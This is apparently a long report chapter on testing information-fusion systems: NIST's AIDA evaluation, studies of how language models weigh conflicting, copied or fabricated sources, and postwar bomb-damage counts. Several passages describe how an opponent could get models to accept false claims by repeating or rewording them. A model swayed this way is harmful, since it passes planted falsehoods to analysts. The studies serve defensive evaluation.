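The first full test used the conflict between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and 2015. *A Study in Contradiction* (Tracey, Bies and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania prepared it. The consortium chose topics with known conflicting accounts, such as who fired on protesters in Kyiv's Maidan square, and collected 13,335 web documents in English, Russian and Ukrainian, including images and video. Annotators marked denials and expressions of doubt, so that "the police did not shoot" counted as a separate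 report.

For each topic, the consortium wrote out the "prevailing theories", the main accounts that experts expected to find in the documents. Each theory came with a list of the events and participants that a system needed to include. One theory about Maidan required an attack, with its victims, attackers, weapons, place and date, and the links between the snipers, the riot police and Russian intelligence.

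NIST's *TAC/TRECVID Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA 2019 Evaluation Plan V1.5* (2019) divided the work into three tasks:

1. Read each document and turn it into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and events with labelled links between them.
2. Merge these into one graph without seeing the documents, a restriction meant to protect the rights of data providers.
3. Given a question, extract several accounts from the merged graph, each free of internal contradictions.

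Teams did the third task both with graphs that software had built and with one that human annotators had built, which kept earlier errors from spoiling the test. For each question, assessors judged at most 14 accounts, on four measures:

- Correctness is the share of links that a passage or image in the documents supports.
- Relevance is the share of events and relations that bear on the question.
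- Coherence is 1 minus the share of items that can't be true together with the rest.
- Coverage is the share of the links in the prevailing theories that the accounts matched.

None of these measures whether an account is true. NIST put real-world truth and source credibility out of scope, so a link from a false rumour counted as correct if a document contained the rumour. The test covered finding the competing accounts and left the choice among them to the user.

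The presentation by OPERA (2019), one of the competing teams, includes these results for the third task:

| Team and graph | Accounts submitted | Theories matched | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, its own software's graph | 24 | 6 | 44% | 3.2% |
| OPERA, its own software's graph | 42 | 4 | 26% | 1.3% |
| Another run on a software-built graph | 7 | 1 | 100% | 0.35% |
| OPERA, annotators' graph | 42 | 2 | 60% | 2.4% |
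| BBN, annotators' graph | 45 | 6 | 81% | 1.5% |

The best system found about a thirtieth of what the theories contained. The run with seven accounts scored perfectly on correctness, relevance and coherence but missed nearly everything. Anyone offered a system because of its precision should also ask for the equivalent of the last column.

Cleaner input improved accuracy but not coverage by much. In *The UTexas system for TAC 2019 SM-KBP Task 3*, Cheng, Tomkovich and colleagues (2019) report that 25% to 37% of their links were correct on software-built graphs and 80% on the annotators' graph, while coverage never rose above 1%. They had no training data from the conflict, so they merged the graphs of three unrelated documents and trained a neural network to extract one of them. These mixtures were much sparser than most of the real graphs, and the network added too few events to its accounts.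 Hand-written rules then removed impossible statements, including one in which a sniper attacked himself.

The low scores partly reflect problems with the test. OPERA complained that GAIA scored higher using its own software's graph than using the annotators' graph, and that the annotators' work had a precision of only 59% when evaluated. In one account, assessors accepted "the strangled woman of Odessa" as a participant but rejected Odessa as her location, and the team could only guess why. If trained people disagree this much about whether a document supports a link, small differences between systems mean little.

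The systems also predate today's language models, so their scores don't show what current software could do. Researchers can now test current software on the same material, which the consortium published in 2025. It contains 10,522 documents and judgments on 77,965 system responses (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2025, *AIDA Scenario 1 Evaluation Topic Source Data, Annotation, Assessment*).

For the last phase, NIST switched to claims about COVID-19 in English, Spanish and Russian. NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022) required systems to find claims related to a given one, label each as supporting, refuting or merely related, and rank them. A claim earned credit only for what it added to the claims ranked above it. Full credit was 119.5 points, 96 of them for what was claimed and how firmly. An exact repeat earned nothing, and the same claim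 from a new speaker earned at most 23.5 points. A display for analysts could use the same rule to keep a widely repeated story from filling the screen.

### Planted and synthetic content

An opponent can plant a false report that contradicts a true one, or outnumber the true report with false ones that agree with each other. Software has made this easier. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that one AI system can run thousands of invented accounts, each with its own posting history, and that fake satellite images can show deployments that never happened. The article is an opinion piece by the founder of an advisory firm, and it doesn't measure how much of this material reaches military systems. But even the possibility matters, as a simple calculation shows.

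Suppose that thousands of accounts say a convoy is crossing the bridge. Let q be the chance that, if there is no convoy, somebody floods the channel with the false claim. The probability of seeing the flood if there is a convoy can't be more than 1, so:

likelihood ratio of the flood ≤ 1 / q

| q | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability at the bridge (20% beforehand) | Highest probability on the back road (2% beforehand) |
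|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% | 67% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% | 29% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 9% |

The formula doesn't include the number of accounts. If one operator could be running all of them, ten thousand accounts are worth no more as evidence than the chance that he isn't. The chance of such a campaign, q, rises as campaigns get cheaper, and it rises most for the claims an opponent most wants people to believe. An estimate of q averaged over harmless topics will therefore be too low for those claims.

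Counting outlets can mislead even without fake accounts. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) gathers 246,000 articles on the war in Ukraine from eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, the US, the UK and China, partly so that researchers can study how the outlets contradict each other. If a country's outlets follow one official line, a majority vote across the sample mostly reflects how many outlets it includes from each country.

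Agreement between different kinds of source is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake. An opponent inventing a convoy has to put decoys on a road for a radar satellite to detect and transmit radio signals for a listening post to intercept. Missing evidence also helps, as it did with the silent seismic stations. A real armoured column should leave tracks, radio traffic and damaged road surfaces. If a thousand social media posts describe a column and a drone with a clear view of the road finds nothing, the posts are probably false.

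An analyst checks an item's provenance by finding out where it came from and what has happened to it since. For a photograph, the analyst can search for earlier copies, compare the buildings and hills with a map, and work out the time of day from the shadows. Suppose 40% of photographs are old, and a search finds an earlier copy of an old one 70% of the time. If the search finds a copy from two years ago, the photograph is not evidence of a convoy today. If it finds nothing, the chance that the photograph is old falls only from 40% to 17%. A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so the search never catches it. Comparing the image with maps and satellite images of the place works better, since a generated street may include a building that they don't show.

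Some cameras and editing programs can attach a cryptographically signed record of the device and later changes. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody altered the file afterwards, but a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen. A missing signature means little, because most cameras don't add one and many websites strip such data from uploads. For fusion, provenance data is often most useful for showing that, say, forty pictures came from one account and should count as one report.

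Krohley proposes relying more on trained people on the ground, whose structured observations would feed the military's AI systems. An online campaign can't easily invent what these people see, but they can still be fooled or bribed, as the case of Curveball shows. Krohley calls their observations "ground truth", but once a system takes them in, they are one more source and can't be used to check that system.

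## Language models as the combining step

The methods described so far let an analyst look up how much each report moved the estimate, but a language model that reads the reports and writes the assessment provides no such number. The model may give a probability and a list of reasons, but it generates both as text, and they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models message threads in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one thread, the consensus on customer retention was about 82%, but an analyst put it at 49%, with a margin of error far too narrow for the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the margin was suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight, and settled on 52% to 55%.

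Evaluators can still measure how much a report counts by changing it and seeing how far the answer moves.

### The double-counting experiment

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses cases with an exact right answer. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each send three yes-or-no reports, and each report has a 65% chance of being right.

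The researchers varied how far the three reports from one source share their errors. They set this dependence, the correlation between any two of the reports being right, at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, reports from the same source err independently, as if three patrols from one battalion had each gone to look at the bridge. At 1, the second and third reports add no information to the first.

The prompt disclosed all these numbers, so a short program could find the correct probability by Bayes' rule. If all six reports are "yes" and the starting probability is 50%, the answers are:

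| Dependence | What one source's three reports are worth, in independent reports | Correct probability | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 78% |

Four models each answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. They answered each case twice, once from a plain list of the reports and once with an added instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. The score, called the mismatch, is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. A mismatch of 0.044 means a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

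When the reports erred independently, the results were:

| Model | Cases in which it followed the instruction (of 744) | Mismatch without the instruction | Mismatch with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol were within 0.1 percentage points of the correct answer in 1,487 of 1,488 cases, so the instruction could not noticeably improve their results. The instruction made them discard four useful reports out of six. They followed it exactly, so their answers had the rule's full error. In a case like the one above, their answer fell from 98% to 78%.

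Luna had the opposite problem. Its most common answer was the starting probability, as if it had received no reports. The instruction helped by moving Luna's answers towards the evidence, but they matched the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. Ranking the four models only by how well they followed the instruction would therefore have put Luna last, although it was the only one that benefited.

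Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and it treated three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. With fully dependent reports, the instruction in the prompt cut Haiku's mismatch from 0.031 to 0.001, but it hurt Haiku's results about as much when the reports were independent.

The researchers also tried a milder note, which explained that a copy adds nothing and that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how they arose. The note never raised any model's mismatch by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less with copies (a gain of 0.003, against 0.030 for the strict rule). Listing the reports under source headings made little difference on average. A different rule, which takes the majority answer of each source's three reports and counts it once, has a mismatch of 0.019 when errors are independent, less than half that of keeping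 the earliest report.

In an exploratory follow-up with 998 cases, the researchers described the dependence in words and withheld the exact numbers. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Nobody could reliably reach the exact figure without them, so the drop isn't evidence of poor judgment, but it does mean that the earlier near-perfect scores partly measured arithmetic. Analysts reading real intelligence reports rarely have such numbers. Prompt wording also affected the results. Haiku's near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 of 998 when the prompt told the models not to show their reasoning.

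### Copies in the news

Real reports aren't labeled to show who copied whom. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is a minimum because the sample left out many likely matches.

They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had only the reports to go on. This is the share of claims that each model accepted:

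| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three reworded reports | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so their acceptance did not depend on whether a claim was true. All four are small or fairly old, and current ones may do better. But the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had a weakness that an opponent could use. It rejected every copied claim when a note gave the copies' shared origin, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. When a note explained that the three versions were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

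Rewording also defeats the usual copy-detection software, which compares text. Metales and colleagues found that such software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. They added a second check for whether the later article mentions any new names. It caught most of the machine rewrites, but only 17% of the ordinary news articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one.

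Removing copies before giving the reports to the model worked better than warning the small models about them. In a test with 15,084 real articles and planted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies when given all the reports. When given one report from each group of suspected copies, it accepted 9% of the lies spread by plain copying and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.2's fell by 10.

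### Identifying a cue without using it

A model can correctly identify which source has the better record and still give that record no weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether 13 models use such records, with 500 invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source has been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. The paper then swaps the two records and leaves everything else unchanged. If the records are the only difference, the odds favour the better source by 7 to 1, so a model that used the records should switch sides whenever they are swapped.

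| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in its choices when the records swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Some models responded to things that should not matter. Changing the order of the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the same model's response to the swapped records from 1 point to 26, and a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers added.

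A model can also recognize that two sources share an origin and still give the second too much weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 pairs of medical papers that reported the same clinical trial. In each of three sets of studies, the model picked out the independent study in 10 of 10 attempts. When it had to combine the evidence, it gave the second paper on the same trial too much credit in 5 of 5. Telling the model to group papers by study reduced this error from 4 of 5 to 0 of 5 in later sets. These samples are very small. The instruction worked well here because two papers on one trial are almost fully dependent, and fully dependent sources should be counted once.

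Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap with fabricated statistics. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the impossible margin of error by itself, it found the specific flaw every time. In the four-source threads, however, impossible figures still gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid figures did. In the retention threads, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure in 12% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the source about half to three quarters of the time.

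A checklist naming the exact statistical flaws made some models rely less on the fabricated figures, but also less on valid ones. The researchers call this blanket scepticism, though the term fits Opus 4.5 less well, because its reliance on the source fell about twice as much when the figures were fabricated as when they were valid. Such a checklist also requires someone to know in advance what kind of fabrication to expect.

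A better way to test how a model will weigh sources is therefore to swap their records and run it again. Asking it which source is more reliable is a poor test.

### Against truth-discovery algorithms

Language models can also do the job of truth-discovery algorithms without training on the data. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on websites' conflicting statements about books, films and flights. It scores them by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

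| Data | Majority vote | Best algorithm | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors, 894 sources | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Film directors, 15 sources | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Flight times and gates, 38 sources | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o mini beat every algorithm on films, books and flights, while the larger GPT-4o lost to the best algorithm on films and narrowly on flights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best on books but did very badly on flights, where 77% of the values it gave were right but it found only 22% of the true ones. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to its score, which is a reason to test the exact model and prompt that people will use.

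The comparison favours the language models somewhat. The researchers ran 16 prompts on each dataset and reported the one that scored best on that same data. With generic prompts that didn't mention books, GPT-4o mini scored at most 0.53 on the book data, well below the best algorithm. The researchers also left out algorithms that detect copying, which did best in the bookshop tests by Dong and colleagues.

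The result on flights is more convincing. The researchers replaced the flight numbers with neutral labels so that the model couldn't draw on timetables it might have seen in training. The best score fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, and 15 of the 16 prompts still beat every algorithm. Part of the model's advantage probably comes from recognizing the same departure time written in two formats, which the algorithms can treat as two different answers.

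### Fixed rules on real rumours

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that decides between conflicting claims without using a language model. It scores each claim on how recent it is, what kind of evidence supports it and how often its source has been right in that field, and weights the three equally. A database record gets 0.90 for evidence and a bare claim gets 0.30. The software ignores the source's stated confidence. If two conflicting claims score within 0.05 of each other, it abstains and keeps both.

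The comparison method always accepted the newest claim. PHEME is a collection of Twitter rumours from nine news events, with labels for whether each rumour proved true. QACC consists of questions with conflicting answers on the web, and MSM consists of synthetic records.

| Data | Fixed rule: cases decided | Fixed rule: right when it decided | Newest claim: cases decided | Newest claim: right when it decided |
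|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME (1,950 cases) | 74% | 18% | 100% | 16% |
| QACC (495 cases) | 21% | 42% | 89% | 38% |
| MSM (3,456 cases) | 58% | 69% | 97% | 59% |

Only the gain on synthetic data was statistically significant. On the real rumours, more than four in five of each method's decisions were wrong, and accepting the newest claim gave the right answer in 16% of all cases, against 13% for the fixed rule. The fixed rule reduced the most harmful kind of error, in which the right answer was available but the software chose a wrong one. This error fell from 12.2% to 3.9% of decisions on QACC and from 23.3% to 12.7% on MSM. The researchers couldn't measure it on PHEME.

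The weak point on the rumours was how the software read the tweets. It used a word list to judge whether each tweet supported or denied the rumour, and no weighting rule can make up for misread claims.

### Abstaining when sources conflict

Language models seldom abstain on their own, even when abstaining would help. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) uses 480 synthetic people whose behaviour is known exactly. Each person has a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and device data, and each source is biased in its own way. For example, people overstate their exercise and plan more than they do.

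A formula that uses an error table for each source, like the one for the drone operator, was more accurate than the language models it was compared with. It learned the tables from cases with known answers. When both had to answer every question, the formula was right 80.3% of the time and the best language model 70.0%. When both could abstain, the formula answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right, while the best language model answered 95.4% and got 71.0% of those right. GPT-5.4 abstained on 5% to 8% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on none.

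Part of the difference comes from the form of the answer. The formula gives a probability for each option, so the researchers could use separate cases to set how close the probabilities had to be for it to abstain. The language models gave only a yes or no on whether to abstain, so there was no threshold to adjust.

Repetition can also lead a model to accept a claim it was right to be unsure about. When Metales and colleagues allowed the answer "unsure", phi4 chose it for about two thirds of the invented claims after one report, but accepted 96% of them after three copies of the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and all of them after three differently worded reports. An opponent may therefore be able to get a system to accept a false claim just by repeating it.

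### Deciding from the news whether an event occurred

Forecasting platforms need to know whether the events people bet on took place, and several groups have tested whether models can find out. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, January 2026) used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to search the web and settle 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. An expert checked a random 100 of the answers and found 4 errors, which puts the error rate between about 2% and 10%.

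Two of those errors were wrong answers. In the other two, the system should have declared the question unanswerable, and it recognized only one of the three such questions in the sample. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have answered all 1,499, because it tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. The agents' errors were also correlated. Two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with a differently prompted agent on 100 or more, so a vote among copies of one model is weaker evidence than a vote among independent agents.

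*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human annotators on roughly 160 questions. The model got the outcome right for 96.9% of them, and both the outcome and the date right for 92.6%.

Both groups used questions from software designed to write clear, checkable ones. Accuracy falls on harder questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites an earlier system that was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 events whose outcomes had been disputed by users of the betting site Polymarket. The models agreed with the final decision in 71.4% to 89.6% of cases.

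That decision came from a vote among holders of a digital token, so it could be wrong. One dispute was over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The models' consistency is also a poor guide to their accuracy, since even the least consistent model gave the same answer all three times in 86% of cases.

The results on disputed events are more relevant to a question such as which side fired on a town. All these tests compare models with people who can read much the same news, so if the news was wrong, the model and the human judge could agree and both be mistaken.

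### Splitting the work

A language model can extract the claims and leave the combining to a formula, or it can do both. Yang and colleagues measured the two steps separately. They gave the trained formula and GPT-5.4 the same claims, once as GPT-5.4 had extracted them from text and once taken straight from the underlying data:

| Claims | Formula combines | GPT-5.4 combines |
|---|---|---|
| Taken straight from the data | 82.3% | 73.5% |
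| Extracted from text by GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 71.4% |

Extraction lost about 2 points, and combining with the language model lost about 9. The comparison isn't quite even, because the formula had learned from cases with known answers and GPT-5.4 hadn't. Giving the model a few worked examples gained 6.5 points and describing each source's bias in words gained about 1, but neither closed the gap with the formula.

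The split also makes more of the work checkable:

| Question | Model extracts, formula combines | Model does both |
|---|---|---|
| Did it read the report correctly? | Compare the extracted claim with the text | Ask for the passage, which may not be what drove the answer |
| How much did this source count? | Read its weight | Remove or change the report and run the model again |
| Did copies count twice? | Look at the origin recorded for each report | Add a copy and see whether the answer moves |
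| What needs retesting after a new model arrives? | The extraction | Everything |

A formula also has problems. It can't use a claim that the extraction missed, and it will treat "possibly a convoy" as "a convoy" if the extraction dropped the doubt. Its weights may be wrong, though people can see them. Making its decisions repeatable also takes care. The software of Jlassi and colleagues gave identical results whenever claims arrived in the same order, but when several programs submitted claims at once, its choice of which of two rival claims to mark as current could vary between runs.

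I expect the split to be the better default wherever an organisation has measured its sources' error rates. Opus and Sol matched the exact answer only when the prompt supplied those rates, and a short program can calculate the same answer from them. Where nobody has measured the rates, a model that does both may well beat a simple vote, as GPT-4o mini did on books, films and flights. An organisation that uses a model this way should test it on past cases with known outcomes, with and without each instruction it plans to use, and keep only the instructions that bring the stated probabilities closer to what happened. Shao and colleagues spent about $100 on their whole experiment with the four models, so cost is not a good reason to skip the test. The test has to cover each combination of model and prompt, which is a lot of testing for a platform with several models, like Maven.

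## Establishing ground truth

All of these tests need past cases with known outcomes. A camera on a bridge can record whether a convoy crossed it, but finding out what happened at a bombed house or to a burnt-out vehicle can take years, and the people involved may never agree.

### Where the truth comes from

Some ways of finding out are more independent of the system under test than others. From most to least independent, they are roughly:

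| Method | Why it is independent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody goes to the place and looks | It is slow and costly, and people may have moved the evidence |
| Exercises | The organisers place the vehicles themselves, or a simulator logs every position | Real opponents and real towns are messier |
| Records that surface later | Somebody wrote them for another purpose | They have gaps, and some copy the system's own output |
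| Expert judgement | Experts may notice things the software ignores | They often read the same reports as the software |
| Agreement with an older system | It usually isn't, because both take in the same data | Errors that both systems make count as correct answers |

Exercises could rank equally with inspection as a source of ground truth. Their organisers know the answer before the system starts, including where there was nothing to find, which inspectors rarely know. Inspection ranks first because it deals with real cases.

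A later record is independent only if its author didn't copy from the system's own files. Official records can also change long after an event. Airwars, a London nonprofit that tracks civilian harm from airstrikes, reported one such change in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths, from strikes in Yemen in 2025, in a report that Congress requires.

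### Experts as the standard

A plain accuracy test mixes up how well a system combines reports with how good the reports were. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, object to it for this reason. The plain test asks whether the error stays within a limit often enough:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

S is the true situation, S′ is the system's estimate, δ is the largest acceptable error and θ is the required probability. A system could pass this test against a clumsy enemy and fail it against a cunning one without any change to the software. Kott and Milks propose giving the same reports to an accepted standard, such as a team of experts, and comparing the errors:

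P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

S″ is the experts' estimate. The formula still contains the true situation S, so S″ sets the pass mark but does not replace S as the ground truth.

DARPA's RAID programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, built software to estimate where hidden fighters were during a battle in a city. Real battles with good records of the enemy's positions were scarce, so the researchers used computer wargames. Five or six retired officers commanded the enemy, typically 20 teams of three fighters in an area of 2 km by 2 km, and could have them hide, lay ambushes and deceive as they liked. The friendly commander learned only 20% to 25% of the enemy positions beforehand. In half of the games, four human assistants kept a running estimate of where the enemy was for him, and in the other half RAID did. The simulator logged every fighter's real position.

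To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and widened the circles until they contained half of the real positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate:

| | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with a radius of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |
| Radius that 60% of estimates stayed within | 76 m | 115 m |

The comparison shows that RAID did better than a competent staff with the same information, however hard the games were. But an estimate can be better than the staff's and still not be good enough to act on. If a deception caused an error of 310 m in the staff's estimate and 300 m in RAID's, RAID would still do better in the comparison. In a city, an error of 76 m can mean the wrong building, and 40% of RAID's estimates had larger errors than that.

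The method also assumes that deception affects the software and the experts about equally. The officers playing the enemy could not tell whether they were facing the software or the experts. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant that they could not design tricks aimed at the software, which a real opponent would have time to find.

Kott and Milks warn that the circles count only the better half of the estimate, and that using 60% of the positions could lead to significantly different conclusions. The circles also don't penalize estimated positions where there was nobody, so a system that scattered more guesses would get a better score. Part of RAID's lead may also come from timing, because the log recorded its estimates for every minute while the staff produced a new one about every 15 minutes.

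Outside a simulator there is no log of what happened, so evaluators often treat the experts' answers as the truth. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a perfect system scores 90%, while a system that makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts scores 100%.

### Common errors in checking

The most basic error is to make the labels from the same sources as the system's answers. Suppose a register lists 100 buildings as barracks, but 20 of them have closed. One system repeats the register, and another notices 15 of the closures. The analysts who prepare the answer key can't tell from images what the buildings are, so they look them up in the register, and the key marks the second system wrong on the 15 closures it noticed.

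| | Score against the key | Really right |
|---|---|---|
| System that repeats the register | 100% | 80% |
| System that notices 15 closures | 85% | 95% |

The worse system scores higher against the key. Adding more buildings to the test wouldn't help, because the key would contain the same error for each closed building.

Checking only the cases that a system flagged does not show how many it missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings are military. System A flags 80 buildings and is right about 60, and system B flags 20 and is right about 15. Inspectors who visit only the flagged buildings will find that 75% of each system's flags are correct, although A missed 40 military buildings and B missed 85. To estimate the misses, inspectors can also visit a random sample of unflagged buildings. If they visited 92 of the 920 buildings that A did not flag and found four military ones, the best estimate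 would be that A missed 40 in all, though a sample that small is compatible with about 10 to 100.

After the 1991 Gulf War, weapons inspectors in Iraq also visited sites that intelligence agencies had not flagged. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that the agencies had not identified all of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The CIA counted 34 sites with suspected links to the chemical weapons programme, while UN inspectors inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons. Visiting only the 34 sites could not have revealed which facilities were missing from the CIA's list.

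People also treat "no evidence of error" as "correct". Suppose 20 of 100 airstrikes harmed civilians, and officers review every strike on video from the air. What a clean review is worth depends on how often they would notice harm:

| Chance of noticing harm | Harmful strikes found | Harmful strikes among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| 50% | 10 | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 90% | 18 | 2 of 82 (2%) |

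In the first row, clearing a strike only lowers the chance that it harmed civilians from 20% to 18%, but the publicly reported figure would be 3 harmful strikes in 100.

On 1 April 2018, US Africa Command carried out a strike near El Buur in Somalia. The next day it announced that it had killed five terrorists and assessed that "no civilians were killed". A year later, the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019).

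### Counting destroyed tanks

Armies have tested their estimates most thoroughly on bomb damage, because people can inspect the targets after a war. In early 1991 American commanders wanted air attacks to destroy roughly half of Iraq's ground equipment before their troops advanced, so they needed a running count of what had been destroyed. Much of that count came from pilots. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports that pilots sometimes couldn't tell a tank from a truck, or whether a vehicle had already been destroyed, so two pilots who bombed the same wreck could report two kills.

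The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* describes how staff discounted pilots' claims. The A-10 attack aircraft had no gun camera to confirm its pilots' claims, and Army intelligence officers accepted 75% of them at first but only a third by the end of the war. That change alone would cut a tally by more than half. They accepted half the claims for some jets with laser-guided bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower* reports an open disagreement between agencies in February, when the CIA estimated that 10% to 15% of Iraqi tanks and artillery in Kuwait had been destroyed and the Pentagon estimated 35%.

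The House Armed Services Committee later used three Republican Guard divisions as a test case. Central Command had estimated that air attacks destroyed 388 of their tanks before the ground offensive. Analysis of U-2 photographs showed that this estimate was at least 100% too high, and perhaps 134%, so the attacks had destroyed between about 166 and 194 tanks. The committee called damage assessment the intelligence agencies' "greatest failure" of the war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993).

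Photographs can also lead analysts to undercount destroyed tanks, because a modern guided weapon may leave only a small hole. Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025) argues that it was the analysts who were wrong, since Iraq eventually lost 3,700 of its 4,280 main battle tanks. That figure includes losses from the ground offensive, so it doesn't show how many tanks the bombing had destroyed beforehand. The committee's comparison is the better test because it covers the same tanks over the same weeks.

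The dispute over NATO's 1999 air war in Kosovo has lasted longer, although both sides used much of the same evidence:

| Count | Tanks | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 122 destroyed | 222 armoured carriers, 454 guns and mortars |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 tanks and self-propelled guns hit, with physical evidence of 26 destroyed, 14 of them tanks | |
| US Air Force draft obtained by Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 destroyed | 18 armoured carriers, 20 artillery pieces |

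*Why Did Slobo Cave? (IV)* (1999) gives the June figures, and a written answer in the UK Parliament (2000) gives NATO's later ones. The Irish Times summarised Newsweek's story. Investigators had spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that they logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with 744 that NATO had called confirmed.

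In the later counts, NATO and its critics agreed that there were 14 wrecked tanks but disagreed about what a missing wreck meant. According to The Independent, General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, told reporters that armies routinely clear the battlefield after a fight and reuse or repair what they recover. NATO could not confirm 60 of its claims and found that nine hits were on decoys. Using other evidence where there was no wreck, it still counted 93 vehicles as hit. If all 93 had been beyond repair, the Serbs would have had to remove 72% of them to leave 26. Some were only damaged, so the true share could be lower.

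Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* defended NATO's count and said that the supposedly suppressed report was a working draft by one part of the assessment team. A critic replied in a letter to the magazine that pilots had claimed 181 tank hits, of which one headquarters thought 124 plausible and another 110. The critic added that staff had reclassified 16 strikes as separate kills after they were first logged as several hits on the same target. The assessors had also found places with many wrecked military and civilian vehicles, some of which pilots had probably mistaken for tanks.

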